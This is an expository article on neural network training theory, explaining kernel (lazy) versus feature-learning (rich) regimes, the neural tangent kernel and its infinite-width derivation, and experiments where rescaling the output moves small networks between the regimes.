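# Kernel behaviour and feature learning in wide neural networks, and which of the two describes trained language models

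## Two ways a wide network can learn, and how to tell them apart

A wide neural network can fit its training data through kernel behaviour or feature learning. In kernel behaviour, the hidden layers barely change from their random initialisation, and training finds a useful combination of the features already present. In feature learning, the hidden layers change to reflect the data. This distinction emerged from 2018 onwards in work on infinitely wide networks. Mathematicians understand kernel behaviour well, but Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, suggests that the lack of a comparable understanding of feature learning may be the largest remaining gap in the theory of practical deep learning.

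### Networks and kernels

A neural network turns an input, such as an image written as a list of numbers, into an output by passing it through layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by a matrix of weights and then applies a simple nonlinear function φ to every result. A network with two hidden layers computes

h₁ = φ(W₁x), h₂ = φ(W₂h₁), f(x) = W₃h₂.

The entries of h₁ and h₂ are the hidden activations, one per neuron. The number of neurons in a hidden layer is its width, n. The activations of the last hidden layer are the network's internal description of the input, and the final matrix, called the readout, converts that description into the output.

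Training starts from random weights. A neuron in the middle of the network adds up n incoming terms, so the usual practice is to draw weights of typical size 1/√n. Terms with random signs partly cancel, and at this size their sum neither explodes nor vanishes as the network gets wider. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights step by step. It measures the loss, a number for how wrong the outputs are on the training examples, and moves all the weights θ a short way in the direction that lowers the loss fastest:

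θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where the learning rate η sets the length of the step.

A kernel method is an older and simpler kind of learner. Its user chooses in advance a function K(x, x′), the kernel, that says how similar two inputs are. The prediction for a new input is a weighted vote of the m training examples:

f(x) = α₁K(x, x₁) + … + α_mK(x, x_m).

Examples that resemble x count far more in the vote than the others do. Training sets only the weights α of the vote. Any valid kernel is also an inner product between two lists of features, K(x, x′) = Φ(x)·Φ(x′), so the vote is a linear fit on the features Φ. A few examples are enough if Φ contains the property that matters for the task. Otherwise, the method has to approximate that property from many individually poor features, which may take a lot of data.

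A neural network can behave in exactly this way. Suppose that only the readout W₃ trains and the earlier layers keep their random weights. The hidden activations are then fixed random features of the input, and training chooses how to combine them. The less obvious case is a network in which every weight trains but none travels far. Such a network stays close to its linearised model, the first-order Taylor expansion around the starting weights θ₀:

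f_lin(x; θ) = f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀).

This model is linear in the weights but nonlinear in the input x. Its features are the entries of the gradient ∇f(x; θ₀), one for each weight, and the random initialisation determines all of them. Its kernel is the neural tangent kernel (NTK), K(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀). Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019) point out in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* that the network and its linearised model are identical when only the readout trains.

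Training can change a network's internal representation or only recombine random features that were there at the start. Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, introduced the term lazy training for runs in which the network and its linearised model follow nearly the same path until training stops. The opposite is usually called rich training.

### Four measurements

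*Weight movement* is the distance between the final and initial weights, divided by the size of the initial weights. Researchers usually compute it layer by layer. Lee and colleagues measured it in networks with three hidden layers, trained on 128 images of handwritten digits for 131,072 steps. As the network's width n increased, the relative movement shrank in proportion to 1/√n in the first and last weight matrices and 1/n in the matrices between them.

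*Activation change* compares the hidden activations on the same input before and after training. One can subtract them neuron by neuron, or use inner products to check whether two inputs with similar activations at the start still have similar activations at the end. If training only rotates the hidden layer, every activation changes but the inner products stay the same. A new readout trained on the rotated layer would do no better than one trained on the original.

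*Kernel change* is change in the empirical NTK, the inner product of gradients computed on an actual finite network at its current weights. A common score is one minus the centred kernel alignment, which measures the similarity of two kernels from 0 to 1, ignoring their overall scale. This measurement is close to the theory but takes a lot of computation, since the gradient for each input has as many entries as the network has weights. Nam, Fonseca and colleagues (2024) left it out of their experiments in *Decoupling Dynamical Richness from Representation Learning* because they judged it infeasible even for moderately sized vision models.

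*Linearised agreement* requires training both the real network and its linearised model from the same start and comparing the results. *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices* (2022) compares their test accuracy while varying a scale factor α that controls laziness. The two accuracies were nearly equal for α above 1, but the real networks did clearly better for α below 1. Two classifiers can have the same accuracy and still misclassify different images, so agreement between their outputs is stronger evidence than similar accuracy.

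### Why the measurements can disagree

A wide network's output can change a lot even if everything inside the network changes only slightly. For example, suppose a hidden layer has 10,000 neurons, with activations of size about 1 and readout weights of size 1/100. At the start the signs are random, so the neurons' contributions mostly cancel and the output has a typical size of 1. If every activation then moves by 0.01 in the direction that raises the output, each neuron adds 0.0001. These additions don't cancel, so the output rises by 1. Gradient descent coordinates the activations in this way, so a network can go from random guessing to a good fit while each neuron's activation changes by about one per cent, or by less in a wider network.

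Starting with smaller readout weights prevents this. If they start at 1/10,000 instead of 1/100, activations have to move by about 1 to produce the same change in output. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, derived both outcomes for a network with one hidden layer. Each neuron's activation moves by about 1/√n under the scaling that leads to a fixed NTK, and by an amount that does not depend on width under the scaling with the smaller readout.

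A network's weights and kernel can also change a lot without the network learning. Nam and colleagues trained a network on handwritten digits with a negligible learning rate and heavy weight decay, which pulls all weights towards zero. After 200 epochs it still classified only about 10% of the images correctly, chance level for ten digits. Yet the alignment between the initial and final kernels of its last hidden layer had fallen from 1.0 to 0.20. Someone who looked only at this alignment, or only at the weights, would have concluded that the network had moved far outside the kernel regime.

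Yang and Hu give an artificial example in which the hidden activations change but the tangent kernel does not. The network has one hidden layer and no nonlinear function, and only its first layer is trained. The activations can move a long way, but the output is linear in the trained weights, so the tangent kernel stays exactly constant and the linearised model is exact. Yang and Hu also studied fully connected networks with tanh or a smoothed ReLU as the nonlinear function (ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero), under a broad family of scalings. They proved that, in the infinite-width limit of these networks, any training run that changes the output either moves the activations or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. They also proved that the activations cannot move by rotation alone in this setting.

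*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes what activation change captures, using the example of a wide network with two hidden layers. Each neuron's activation converges to its starting value, which itself shrinks to zero as the width grows, so measuring neurons one at a time misses what drives the predictions. The example is a good reason not to treat single neurons as the features, but it is not an objection to measuring kernel change or linearised agreement, since neither refers to individual neurons.

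A further difficulty is that a measurement at a single width doesn't settle whether a network is lazy or rich. If the activations of a network with 1,000 neurons per layer change by 5%, that could count as a little or a lot. Theory therefore classifies training by how the change scales with the width n. Karkada writes the total change in a hidden layer as ‖Δh‖ ∼ nʳ, where the richness r lies between 0 and 1/2 for training that is stable and makes progress. The layer's activations have size √n, so the relative change scales as n^(r−1/2). At r = 0, the lazy end, it falls tenfold when the width goes from 100 to 10,000. At r = 1/2, which the maximal update parametrisation (μP) achieves by scaling each layer's weights and updates suitably, it stays constant. At r = 1/4 it falls only about threefold, so a network can be lazy in the infinite limit and still may look rich at every practical width.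 Karkada estimates the first term that the linearised model leaves out as ‖Δh‖²/n, which vanishes with width for every r below 1/2. This is why activation change and linearised agreement give the same answer for very wide networks near the start of training, even if they differ in small ones.

### Features that change and features that help

"Feature learning" has a weak and a strong sense, and people often confuse them. In the weak sense, training changes the hidden activations by an amount that does not vanish as the width grows. Yang and Hu's formal definition is roughly this, applied to the last hidden layer. In the strong sense, the activations come to represent something useful, such as a property of the input that helps the network with examples it has never seen. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field by fourteen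 researchers, lists a formal definition of learned features among the open problems. It reports agreement on a minimum requirement that training must change the activations on a given input, which is the weak sense.

That minimum is necessary for the strong sense, because a representation that has not changed cannot have become useful through training, but it is far from sufficient. Nam and colleagues trained ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on the ten-class photograph collection CIFAR-10, first with the true labels and then with all labels shuffled at random. Both networks fitted their training sets perfectly. On new images, the first was right 95.0% of the time and the second 9.5%, about the same as guessing. To compare the training dynamics, the researchers used a score that measures whether the last hidden layer has collapsed onto the few directions needed for the output, which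 is typical of rich training. The score, which runs from 0 (the richest) to 1, was 0.031 with true labels and 0.034 with shuffled ones.

Göring, London and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Feature Learning from Generalization in Neural Networks*, ran a similar test with kernel change. Kernel change did not separate true labels from shuffled ones for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. It did at first on a synthetic task, but the difference disappeared when they multiplied the network's output by a constant, which hardly affected the test error. They propose measuring the usefulness of features separately, as the test error of the network's own NTK predictor minus the test error of the trained network. This is a sensible measure of feature learning in the strong sense, though it doesn't show what the features represent.

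Rich training can even make a network generalise worse. In another experiment, Nam and colleagues wrote the correct label into the first ten pixels of each training image of a digit, and wrote random labels there in the test images. A network with all its layers trained learned to depend on those pixels, a feature that worked very well on the training set, and did badly on the test. The same kind of network with only its readout trained had to rely on the whole image and did better. This experiment was contrived, but *Over-Alignment vs Over-Fitting* (2026) notes that in practice, too, an intermediate strength of feature learning tends to generalise best.

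Good performance also doesn't prove that features changed, because random features are good enough for some tasks. In Nam and colleagues' tests on unaltered digits, a convolutional network reached 96.8% accuracy with only its readout trained, against 99.1% with all layers trained. The label "rich" also gives little information about what a network has learned, because networks with very different inductive biases can all fall under it, as *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) points out.

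### A property of the run

Lazy and rich are properties of a training run, not of an architecture, so transformers as a class can't be called either one. Chizat and colleagues showed that laziness comes from a choice of scale, often an implicit one, and that almost any model with adjustable parameters can train lazily if its output starts near zero and is then multiplied by a large enough factor. According to Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization*, the scale of the initial weights, the learning rate and the width together determine the regime of an infinitely wide network.

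The way a network learns affects what it computes. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) trains a plain network to decide whether two symbols are the same or different, and varies a single scale parameter. In the rich setting, the network learns the concept of sameness and applies it to new symbols. In the lazy setting, it relies on statistical associations, which take a lot of data to learn and are sensitive to the input dimension.

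Architecture also matters. Nam and colleagues found that VGG-16, an older image classifier, trained lazily on a hundred-class photograph collection without batch normalisation (a step that rescales activations during training) and richly with it. But the regime can change during a run even when the architecture, scale and learning rate are fixed. When the same researchers trained a small transformer on arithmetic modulo 97, it had fitted every training example by step 200, but its accuracy on new examples was only 5.2% and its richness score was 0.51. By step 3,000, its accuracy on new examples had risen to 99.8% and the score had dropped to 0.11. A measurement at step 200 would have put this run in the wrong regime, so anyone who calls a network lazy or rich has to specify the period of training they mean.

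## The infinitely wide network that behaves as a fixed kernel

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that a network can behave as a kernel method even when all of its weights are trained. As the hidden layers get wider, the tangent kernel approaches a fixed function that can be calculated before training starts. The argument uses little more than the chain rule and the law of large numbers, and one hidden layer is enough to illustrate it.

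### The network before training

Write the network as

f(x) = (1/√n) [a₁φ(w₁·x) + … + aₙφ(wₙ·x)].

Neuron i has a vector of incoming weights wᵢ and a single readout weight aᵢ. All the weights start as independent Gaussian random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The factor 1/√n in front scales down the output, as small initial weights do in ordinary networks. Researchers call this way of writing a network the NTK parametrisation.

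At the start, the output is a sum of n independent random terms, so by the central limit theorem it approaches a Gaussian distribution as n grows. The outputs on several inputs also become jointly Gaussian. An infinitely wide random network is therefore a draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions that is fully specified by a mean and a covariance. Here the mean is zero and the covariance is

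Σ(x, x′) = E[φ(w·x)φ(w·x′)],

where E is the average over random weights w. Radford Neal proved this in the 1990s for networks with one hidden layer. Halverson (2026), in *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, recounts that the result lay quiet for years, until the success of deep learning in the 2010s led researchers to extend it to deep, convolutional and attention networks. It describes untrained networks, and Jacot and colleagues supplied the counterpart for training.

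### From moving weights to a moving function

Gradient flow is gradient descent with infinitely small steps: dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Suppose the loss L is a sum over m training examples, and let ℓ′ⱼ be the derivative of example j's loss with respect to the network's output on that example. By the chain rule, the weights move as

dθ/dt = −[ℓ′₁∇f(x₁) + … + ℓ′ₘ∇f(xₘ)].

The output on any input x, whether or not it is in the training set, changes only because the weights change. Its speed is ∇f(x)·dθ/dt, which gives

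df(x)/dt = −[K(x, x₁)ℓ′₁ + … + K(x, xₘ)ℓ′ₘ], with K(x, x′) = ∇f(x)·∇f(x′).

This is the function-space equation, and K is the neural tangent kernel at the current weights. Each training example pushes the output on x in the direction that would reduce that example's loss, with a strength set by the kernel. If K(x, xⱼ) is zero, example j has no direct effect on the output on x.

The equation is exact for gradient flow in a network of any width. By itself it isn't much help, because K depends on the weights, so it is random at the start and changes throughout training. Jacot and colleagues proved that both difficulties disappear as the width goes to infinity.

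### Why the kernel becomes deterministic and stays constant

In the network with one hidden layer, the gradients for neuron i are

∂f/∂aᵢ = φ(wᵢ·x)/√n and ∂f/∂wᵢ = aᵢφ′(wᵢ·x)x/√n.

Multiplying the gradients for two inputs and adding up over the neurons gives the kernel:

K(x, x′) = (1/n) Σᵢ [φ(wᵢ·x)φ(wᵢ·x′) + aᵢ²φ′(wᵢ·x)φ′(wᵢ·x′) x·x′].

This is an average of n independent, identically distributed terms. By the law of large numbers, it converges to the expected value of one term, with random deviations of about 1/√n. Two very wide networks with different random weights therefore start with almost the same kernel, although they compute different functions.

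The expected value sometimes has a simple formula. For ReLU neurons and inputs of length 1, the expressions that Lee and colleagues list combine to

K(x, x′) = [sin γ + 2(π − γ)cos γ]/2π,

where γ is the angle between the two inputs in radians. The kernel is 1 for identical inputs, 0.80 for inputs 30° apart, 0.16 for inputs at right angles and 0 for opposite ones.

Both gradients contain the factor 1/√n, so in one unit of training time each weight moves by about 1/√n, compared with a starting size of about 1. This changes each neuron's contribution to the output by the movement times the gradient, or about 1/n. As in the previous section's example, the n changes add up to a change of order one.

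| Width n | Movement of each weight | Output change per neuron | Total output change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001 | 0.000001 | 1 |

These changes don't add up in the kernel, because the kernel is an average. If every term in it changes by about 1/√n, the average changes by at most about 1/√n. Similar scaling makes the linearised model exact as n grows. The largest terms it omits multiply the movement of aᵢ by the movement of wᵢ. Each product has size 1/n, there are n of them, and the factor in front of the network is 1/√n, so their total is only 1/√n.

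### A hidden layer in a deeper network

A weight matrix between two hidden layers has n² entries instead of a few per neuron, so the count is different. Let gⱼ be the activations of the lower layer, and let neuron i of the upper layer receive

hᵢ = (1/√n) [Wᵢ₁g₁ + … + Wᵢₙgₙ].

The output's gradient with respect to Wᵢⱼ is gⱼ/√n multiplied by the output's sensitivity to hᵢ, which is about 1/√n. The gradient is therefore about 1/n, and each weight moves by about 1/n, or 0.0001 at a width of 10,000. Each weight's movement changes the output by about 1/n², so the n² weights together again change it by order one.

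The activations move more than the individual weights. The change in hᵢ is 1/√n times a sum of n terms of size 1/n, or 1/√n in total. The terms add up instead of cancelling because gradient descent changes Wᵢⱼ in proportion to gⱼ, the activation that the weight multiplies. With random signs, the total would be only 1/n. At a width of 10,000, each activation in the middle of the network moves by about 0.01, while the weights feeding it move by 0.0001. These rates agree with the weight movements that Lee and colleagues measured in networks with three hidden layers.

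Jacot and colleagues described the shrinking movement of the activations as "somewhat counterintuitive", since people generally assume that hidden layers are there to learn good representations. The lower layers do still contribute to learning. The limiting kernel of a deep network follows from a rule applied layer by layer:

K_(l+1)(x, x′) = K_l(x, x′) Σ̇_(l+1)(x, x′) + Σ_(l+1)(x, x′).

Here Σ_(l+1) is the Gaussian-process covariance at that depth, and Σ̇_(l+1) is the corresponding average with φ′ in place of φ. The last term comes from training the top layer, and the product comes from training the layers below it. Freezing the lower layers would remove the product, and the resulting kernel would make different predictions. K depends on the depth, the nonlinear function and the variance of the initial weights, but not on the training labels.

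Jacot and colleagues checked both claims on small problems. They initialised networks of widths 500 and 10,000 ten times each and compared the kernels before and after 200 training steps. The average kernel was very similar at the two widths. The narrower networks' kernels varied more between initialisations and grew noticeably during training, while the wider networks' kernels stayed almost fixed.

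### The solution for squared loss

With a constant kernel, the function-space equation can be solved exactly for the squared loss, ½Σⱼ(f(xⱼ) − yⱼ)², where yⱼ is the correct output for example j. The derivative ℓ′ⱼ is then just the error rⱼ = f(xⱼ) − yⱼ. If **K** is the m × m table of kernel values between training examples, the errors obey dr/dt = −**K**r, so

r(t) = e^(−**K**t) r(0).

The errors on the training set determine how the output moves everywhere else. For a new input x, let k(x) be the list of its kernel values with the m training examples. Adding up the movement over time gives

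f_t(x) = f₀(x) + k(x)·**K**⁻¹(I − e^(−**K**t))(y − f₀),

where f₀ on the right is the list of starting outputs on the training examples and I is the identity matrix. After a long time the exponential vanishes. Averaging over random initialisations also removes the starting outputs, which have mean zero, and what remains is

f(x) = k(x)·**K**⁻¹y.

This is kernel regression, the weighted vote of training examples from the previous section, with the vote weights α = **K**⁻¹y. A single trained network also keeps a random remainder from its starting function, which is zero on the training examples but generally not elsewhere. Networks with different starting weights therefore agree on the training set and differ on new inputs. Lee and colleagues derived the size of this spread and showed that it differs from the uncertainty that Bayesian inference would give, except when only the readout is trained.

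For example, take the ReLU kernel above and two training inputs of length 1 that are 30° apart, with correct outputs 1 and 0. Suppose the network's output starts at zero. The table **K** has 1 on the diagonal and 0.80 off it, and the vote weights are 2.79 and −2.24. A new input between the two, 10° from the first and 20° from the second, has kernel values of 0.96 and 0.89. We can calculate the trained network's output on it without training a network or examining any neurons, as 0.96 × 2.79 − 0.89 × 2.24, or about 0.68.

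### Components with large eigenvalues come first

The solution also gives the order in which the network learns. An eigenvector of **K** is a pattern of outputs over the training examples that **K** only rescales, by a factor λ called its eigenvalue. The error along each eigenvector shrinks as e^(−λt), independently of the others, so the network learns patterns with larger eigenvalues faster.

In the example with two inputs, one eigenvector corresponds to both outputs rising together and has eigenvalue 1.8. The other corresponds to one output rising while the other falls and has eigenvalue 0.2. At t = 2, the error in the average of the two outputs is down to 3% of its starting value, but the error in their difference is still at 67%. The outputs are 0.65 and 0.32. The second output started at its target of 0, so training has temporarily made it worse. The two inputs are similar under the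 kernel, so the network fits the average of the outputs long before it fits their difference. By t = 20, the outputs are 0.99 and 0.01.

The gaps are much larger on real data. Jacot and colleagues computed the three largest eigenvalues for 512 images of handwritten digits, using a network of width 10,000, and obtained 0.0457, 0.00108 and 0.00078. They averaged the loss over examples instead of summing it, which makes the eigenvalues smaller. The component with the largest eigenvalue is almost constant across the images. After 100 steps at a learning rate of 1, about 1% of the error along it would remain, compared with 90% and 92% along the next two. Reducing those to 1% would take about 4,300 and 5,900 steps, and the other 509 components would take even longer.

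Jacot and colleagues tested this prediction by choosing a target that differed from the network's starting function only along the second component. An infinitely wide network would then approach the target in a straight line. They trained networks of widths 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and the wider ones deviated less from the line. The narrow networks learned faster than predicted, possibly because their kernels grew during training, which has the same effect as a higher learning rate.

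For many common kernels, smooth functions have large eigenvalues and rapidly oscillating ones have small eigenvalues. A network with such a kernel fits the smooth part of the target first, a tendency known as spectral bias. This is a reason to stop training early, because the components still unfitted at that point are often mostly noise. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* (2020) cites four earlier studies in which neural networks fitted low frequencies before high ones, and the theory offers a mechanism for this.

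However, spectral bias is weak evidence that a particular network is in the kernel regime. Simon and colleagues describe a similar order of learning in deep linear networks, which multiply the input by a series of weight matrices without any nonlinear function. These networks learn the strongest relations between inputs and outputs first, and this order is more pronounced when they start from small weights, which is a condition for rich training.

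### What the limit explains

The theory explained how gradient descent can reach zero training error. The squared loss is a complicated function of the network's weights, with many places where training might get stuck, but it is a simple bowl-shaped function of the outputs. With a constant kernel, training can be described in terms of the outputs alone. If all the eigenvalues of **K** are positive, every component of the error shrinks to zero whatever the labels are, so an infinitely wide network can fit random labels as well as true ones. Jacot and colleagues proved that the eigenvalues are positive for distinct inputs of length 1 if the network has at least one hidden layer and its nonlinear function is not a polynomial.

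Lee and colleagues extended the argument to large finite widths and to gradient descent with steps of finite size. The argument can seem circular, because the errors shrink only if the kernel stays nearly constant, which requires that the weights don't move far, which in turn depends on the errors shrinking. They resolve this by induction over training steps. As long as the kernel is close to its starting value, each step reduces the error by at least a fixed factor. Since the size of a step is proportional to the remaining error, the step sizes shrink geometrically and have a finite sum. At sufficient width, that sum is too small to take the weights out of the region where the kernel is nearly constant.

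In this proof, the required width grows as 1/λ_min⁴ if the other constants stay the same, where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue. Moving the two training inputs in the example from 30° apart to 3° apart lowers λ_min from 0.20 to 0.01, which raises the required width by a factor of more than 100,000. The bound is much too pessimistic to guide practice, but it shows that a problem is harder for a lazy network when similar inputs have different labels, because the weights must move further to fit them.

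The theory also made generalisation error predictable. *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks* calculates the average test error of kernel regression for a finite number of training examples, using the kernel's eigenvalues and the target function. According to Simon and colleagues, later versions of this calculation accurately predict the test error of linearised networks on arbitrary targets. Linearised models also reproduce double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows.

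*The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) derives a limit on what any fixed kernel can learn. It gives each target function a learnability, which measures how much of that function the trained model recovers on average. The learnabilities of a complete set of mutually orthogonal functions add up to at most the number of training examples, and to exactly that number when there is no regularisation. With 1,000 examples, a kernel method can reliably learn at most 1,000 such functions, and a kernel that is good at learning some functions has to be worse at others.

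In an infinitely wide network, the architecture and initialisation determine how this budget is divided. Generalisation depends on whether the target lies along the components with large eigenvalues, which Lavie and colleagues call a problem of spectral alignment. If it doesn't, only more data can improve generalisation, because training can't change the kernel. Simon and colleagues note that linearised models often overestimate how much data real networks need.

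### How closely finite networks follow the prediction

Lee and colleagues compared real networks with the linearised prediction. In one test, they trained a network with five hidden layers of width 2,048 on 256 photographs of horses and planes. The outputs, a random selection of individual weights, and the training and test losses all stayed close to the predicted curves. In another, they trained 100 networks of width 8,192, each from a different random start, on 128 examples. The mean and spread of the networks' outputs matched the Gaussian-process formulas throughout training.

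Their largest test used a wide residual network, a type of convolutional image classifier, with 1,024 channels in every layer (width in such networks is measured in channels). They trained it and its linearised model on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, using squared loss and small random batches. The two models' loss and accuracy curves agreed closely, as did their outputs on randomly chosen images.

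The kernel computed from the actual network at its random initialization gave better predictions than the infinite-width formula. The kernel's measured change during training was closer to 1/n than to the proven bound of 1/√n, while a finite network's initial kernel differs randomly from the infinite-width limit by about 1/√n. For these networks, the error from using the infinite-width kernel therefore came mostly from the random initialization.

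The agreement between a network and its linearised model got worse with more training examples and better with greater width. It also depended on the loss. Under cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers and language models, the outputs can keep growing after every example is classified correctly, because greater confidence still lowers the loss. If the two models had already separated by then, they diverged much further late in training. Wider networks stayed close to the linearised model's predictions for longer.

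These experiments are strong evidence that the limit can be accurate at widths people can train, but weaker evidence about ordinary training, because Lee and colleagues chose learning rates small enough for gradient flow to be a good approximation. The researchers suggested that "a surprising number of realistic neural networks" might be in this regime, but also noted that some layers of modern networks might be far from it. Later comparisons of image classifiers with their own kernels tested that suggestion under more usual conditions.

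### The assumptions behind the limit

The learning rate must be small. Jacot and colleagues assume gradient flow. Lee and colleagues allow finite steps, but with squared loss the learning rate must be below 2/(λ_min + λ_max), where λ_min and λ_max are the smallest and largest eigenvalues of the limiting kernel. This threshold is 1 in the example with two inputs. The theorem doesn't cover larger steps, even if training with them would succeed.

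The width goes to infinity while the number of layers stays fixed. Jacot and colleagues took the layer widths to infinity one after another, while Lee and colleagues increased them all together. The constants in both proofs depend on the depth, so neither result covers networks that get deeper as they get wider.

The training set also stays the same as the width grows, since more examples can lower λ_min and increase how far the weights have to move. Jacot and colleagues proved that the kernel is constant over any fixed period of training. For squared loss, Lee and colleagues proved that the network stays within about 1/√n of its linearised model however long training runs, because the errors shrink exponentially and the weights stop moving.

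The result depends on how the weights and learning rates scale with the width n, but it doesn't require the unusual NTK parametrisation. In the standard parametrisation, where the factor 1/√n is part of the initial weights, the sum of squared gradients is about n times larger, so the learning rate has to shrink as 1/n to keep training stable. Lee and colleagues proved that the network then approaches its linearised model in the same way.

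With a different scaling, such as μP, hidden activations still change during training in the infinite-width limit. Simon and colleagues conclude that the NTK limit is tractable but probably not the right infinite-width limit for studying deep learning.

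## Small networks moved between the regimes by rescaling the output

Chizat and colleagues showed that multiplying a model's output by a large constant α is enough to make it train lazily, meaning that it stays close to its linearised model. Great width can also do this, but rescaling works even for a network with a few dozen neurons or a model with a single weight. When α is large, a tiny change in the weights is enough to fit the data, and almost any smooth function is close to a straight line over such a short distance.

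### Why a large multiplier makes a model lazy

The model h(w) = w² − 1 has one weight. It starts at w = 1, where its output is 0. The prediction is αh(w) and the correct output is 1, so gradient descent stops when α(w² − 1) = 1, at w = √(1 + 1/α). The linearised model replaces the curve with its tangent at w = 1, which is 2(w − 1), and stops at w = 1 + 1/(2α).

| α | Final weight | Final weight, linearised | Change in the slope of h |
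|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.414 | 1.500 | 41% |
| 10 | 1.049 | 1.050 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 1.005 | 1.005 | 0.5% |

This model's only tangent feature is the slope of h, and the tangent kernel is the square of that slope. During training, the kernel doubles at α = 1 but grows by only 1% at α = 100, although the prediction goes from 0 to 1 in both cases.

Chizat and colleagues turned this into a general criterion by looking at a single step of gradient descent. Let J be the first derivatives of the model's outputs with respect to its weights, H the second derivatives, and r the initial error. A step with learning rate η lowers the loss L by a fraction of about η‖∇L‖²/L. The same step changes J by a fraction of at most η‖∇L‖‖H‖/‖J‖. Training is lazy when the loss falls a lot before J has changed much, so the first fraction has to be far larger than the second. For the squared loss, ‖∇L‖ is roughly ‖J‖‖r‖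 and L is ‖r‖²/2. Leaving out the factor of 2, the condition becomes

κ = ‖r‖ ‖H‖ / ‖J‖² ≪ 1.

The ratio ‖H‖/‖J‖² compares the model's curvature with its squared gradient. Multiplying the output by α multiplies both J and H by α, so the ratio falls as 1/α. In the example, κ is 1/(2α), close to the change in slope in the table. A small κ is sufficient for lazy training, but Chizat and colleagues point out that training can also be lazy when κ is not small.

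The output has to start near zero so that the error r does not grow with α, which would cancel the gain. This can be done by subtracting the network's initial output from all its later outputs, or by giving every neuron a twin with the same incoming weights and the opposite readout weight. Chizat and colleagues also divide the loss by α², so that the output initially changes at the same speed for every α. They proved that, over a fixed training time, the weights then move by about 1/α and end up within about 1/α² of the linearised model's weights. The proof assumes that the model and the loss are smooth, but not that the model has neurons or layers.

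Several ordinary choices have the same effect as a multiplier. In a ReLU network with q layers and no bias terms, multiplying all the initial weights by λ is equivalent to multiplying the output by λ^q. Doubling the initial weights of a five-layer network therefore corresponds to α = 32, again provided that the initial output stays small. Width also enters through the scale. For a network with one hidden layer of n neurons and a factor c(n) in front of the sum, Chizat and colleagues bound κ by roughly

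1/√n + 1/(n·c(n)).

With c(n) = 1/√n, as in the NTK parametrisation, both terms vanish as the network gets wider. With c(n) = 1/n, which gives the mean-field limit, the second term stays at 1 at any width, and the network can keep learning features.

### Three teacher neurons and 200 students

The difference is easy to see in a network small enough to draw. Simon and colleagues reproduced an experiment of Chizat and colleagues in which a "student" network learns to imitate a fixed "teacher" network. The inputs have two dimensions, so each neuron's incoming weights are an arrow in the plane. The teacher has three ReLU neurons. The student has 200, and computes

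f(x) = (α/200) [a₁ReLU(w₁·x) + … + a₂₀₀ReLU(w₂₀₀·x)].

With α = 0.1, the students' arrows grow a lot and turn until they cluster around the directions of the teacher's three neurons. With α = 30, the arrows hardly move, even though the loss falls.

The multiplier α accounts for this, because the output is α times the average contribution of a neuron. For an output of 1, that average must be 10 when α is 0.1, but only about 0.03 when α is 30. The weights have to grow to produce an average of 10, whereas slight coordinated changes to them are enough for 0.03. The NTK parametrisation would correspond to α = √200, or about 14, so the lazy run has roughly twice that multiplier and the rich run has less than a hundredth of it.

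In two dimensions, 200 random neurons cover every direction fairly densely, so a lazy student has good features available. In 100 dimensions, 50 random neurons are unlikely to include one that points close to a teacher neuron. Chizat and colleagues trained such a student on 1,000 examples, again with a teacher of three neurons, and found that its test loss rose as they increased the initial weights, then levelled off at exactly the value for the linearised model. Adding neurons to a lazy student didn't help either. With the output scaled by 1/√n, the test loss was high at large widths, while with 1/n it stayed close to zero.

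### Initial size decides between dense and sparse solutions

In most networks, one can observe that lazy and rich training find different solutions but can't write the solutions down. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, analysed a model simple enough to solve for every initial scale. Its prediction is a plain linear function of the input, β·x, but each coefficient is a difference of two squares:

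βᵢ = uᵢ² − vᵢ².

This is a two-layer network in which each hidden neuron receives only one input coordinate. All the weights uᵢ and vᵢ start at the same size s, so every coefficient starts at zero. There are fewer training examples than coefficients, so many choices of β fit the data perfectly, and the question is which one gradient descent finds.

Woodworth and colleagues proved that, for very large s, gradient descent finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients (the smallest L2 norm). Kernel regression would give the same solution, because the tangent kernel at the start of training is 8s² times the ordinary inner product of the inputs. As s goes to zero, gradient descent instead finds the solution with the smallest L1 norm, the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Minimising this norm tends to set most coefficients to exactly zero, and no kernel method is biased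 towards such solutions.

This happens because the gradient for each weight is proportional to the weight, so the weights grow or shrink exponentially. With a single training example x, the coefficients throughout training are βᵢ = 2s² sinh(νxᵢ), where sinh is the hyperbolic sine and ν is the same for every coefficient. If s is large, a small ν is enough to fit the example, and sinh is nearly linear in that range, so the coefficients are nearly proportional to the coordinates of x. If s is small, fitting the example requires a large ν, where sinh grows exponentially, so a coordinate that is modestly larger than the others gets a far larger coefficient.

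For example, suppose the only training input is (2, 1) and the correct output is 2. The solutions for different starting sizes are as follows.

| Starting size s | β₁ | β₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Very large (minimum L2 norm) | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |
| Towards zero (minimum L1 norm) | 1 | 0 |

All of these fit the training example but make different predictions on other inputs. On the input (0, 1), the output ranges from 0.40 down to 0.

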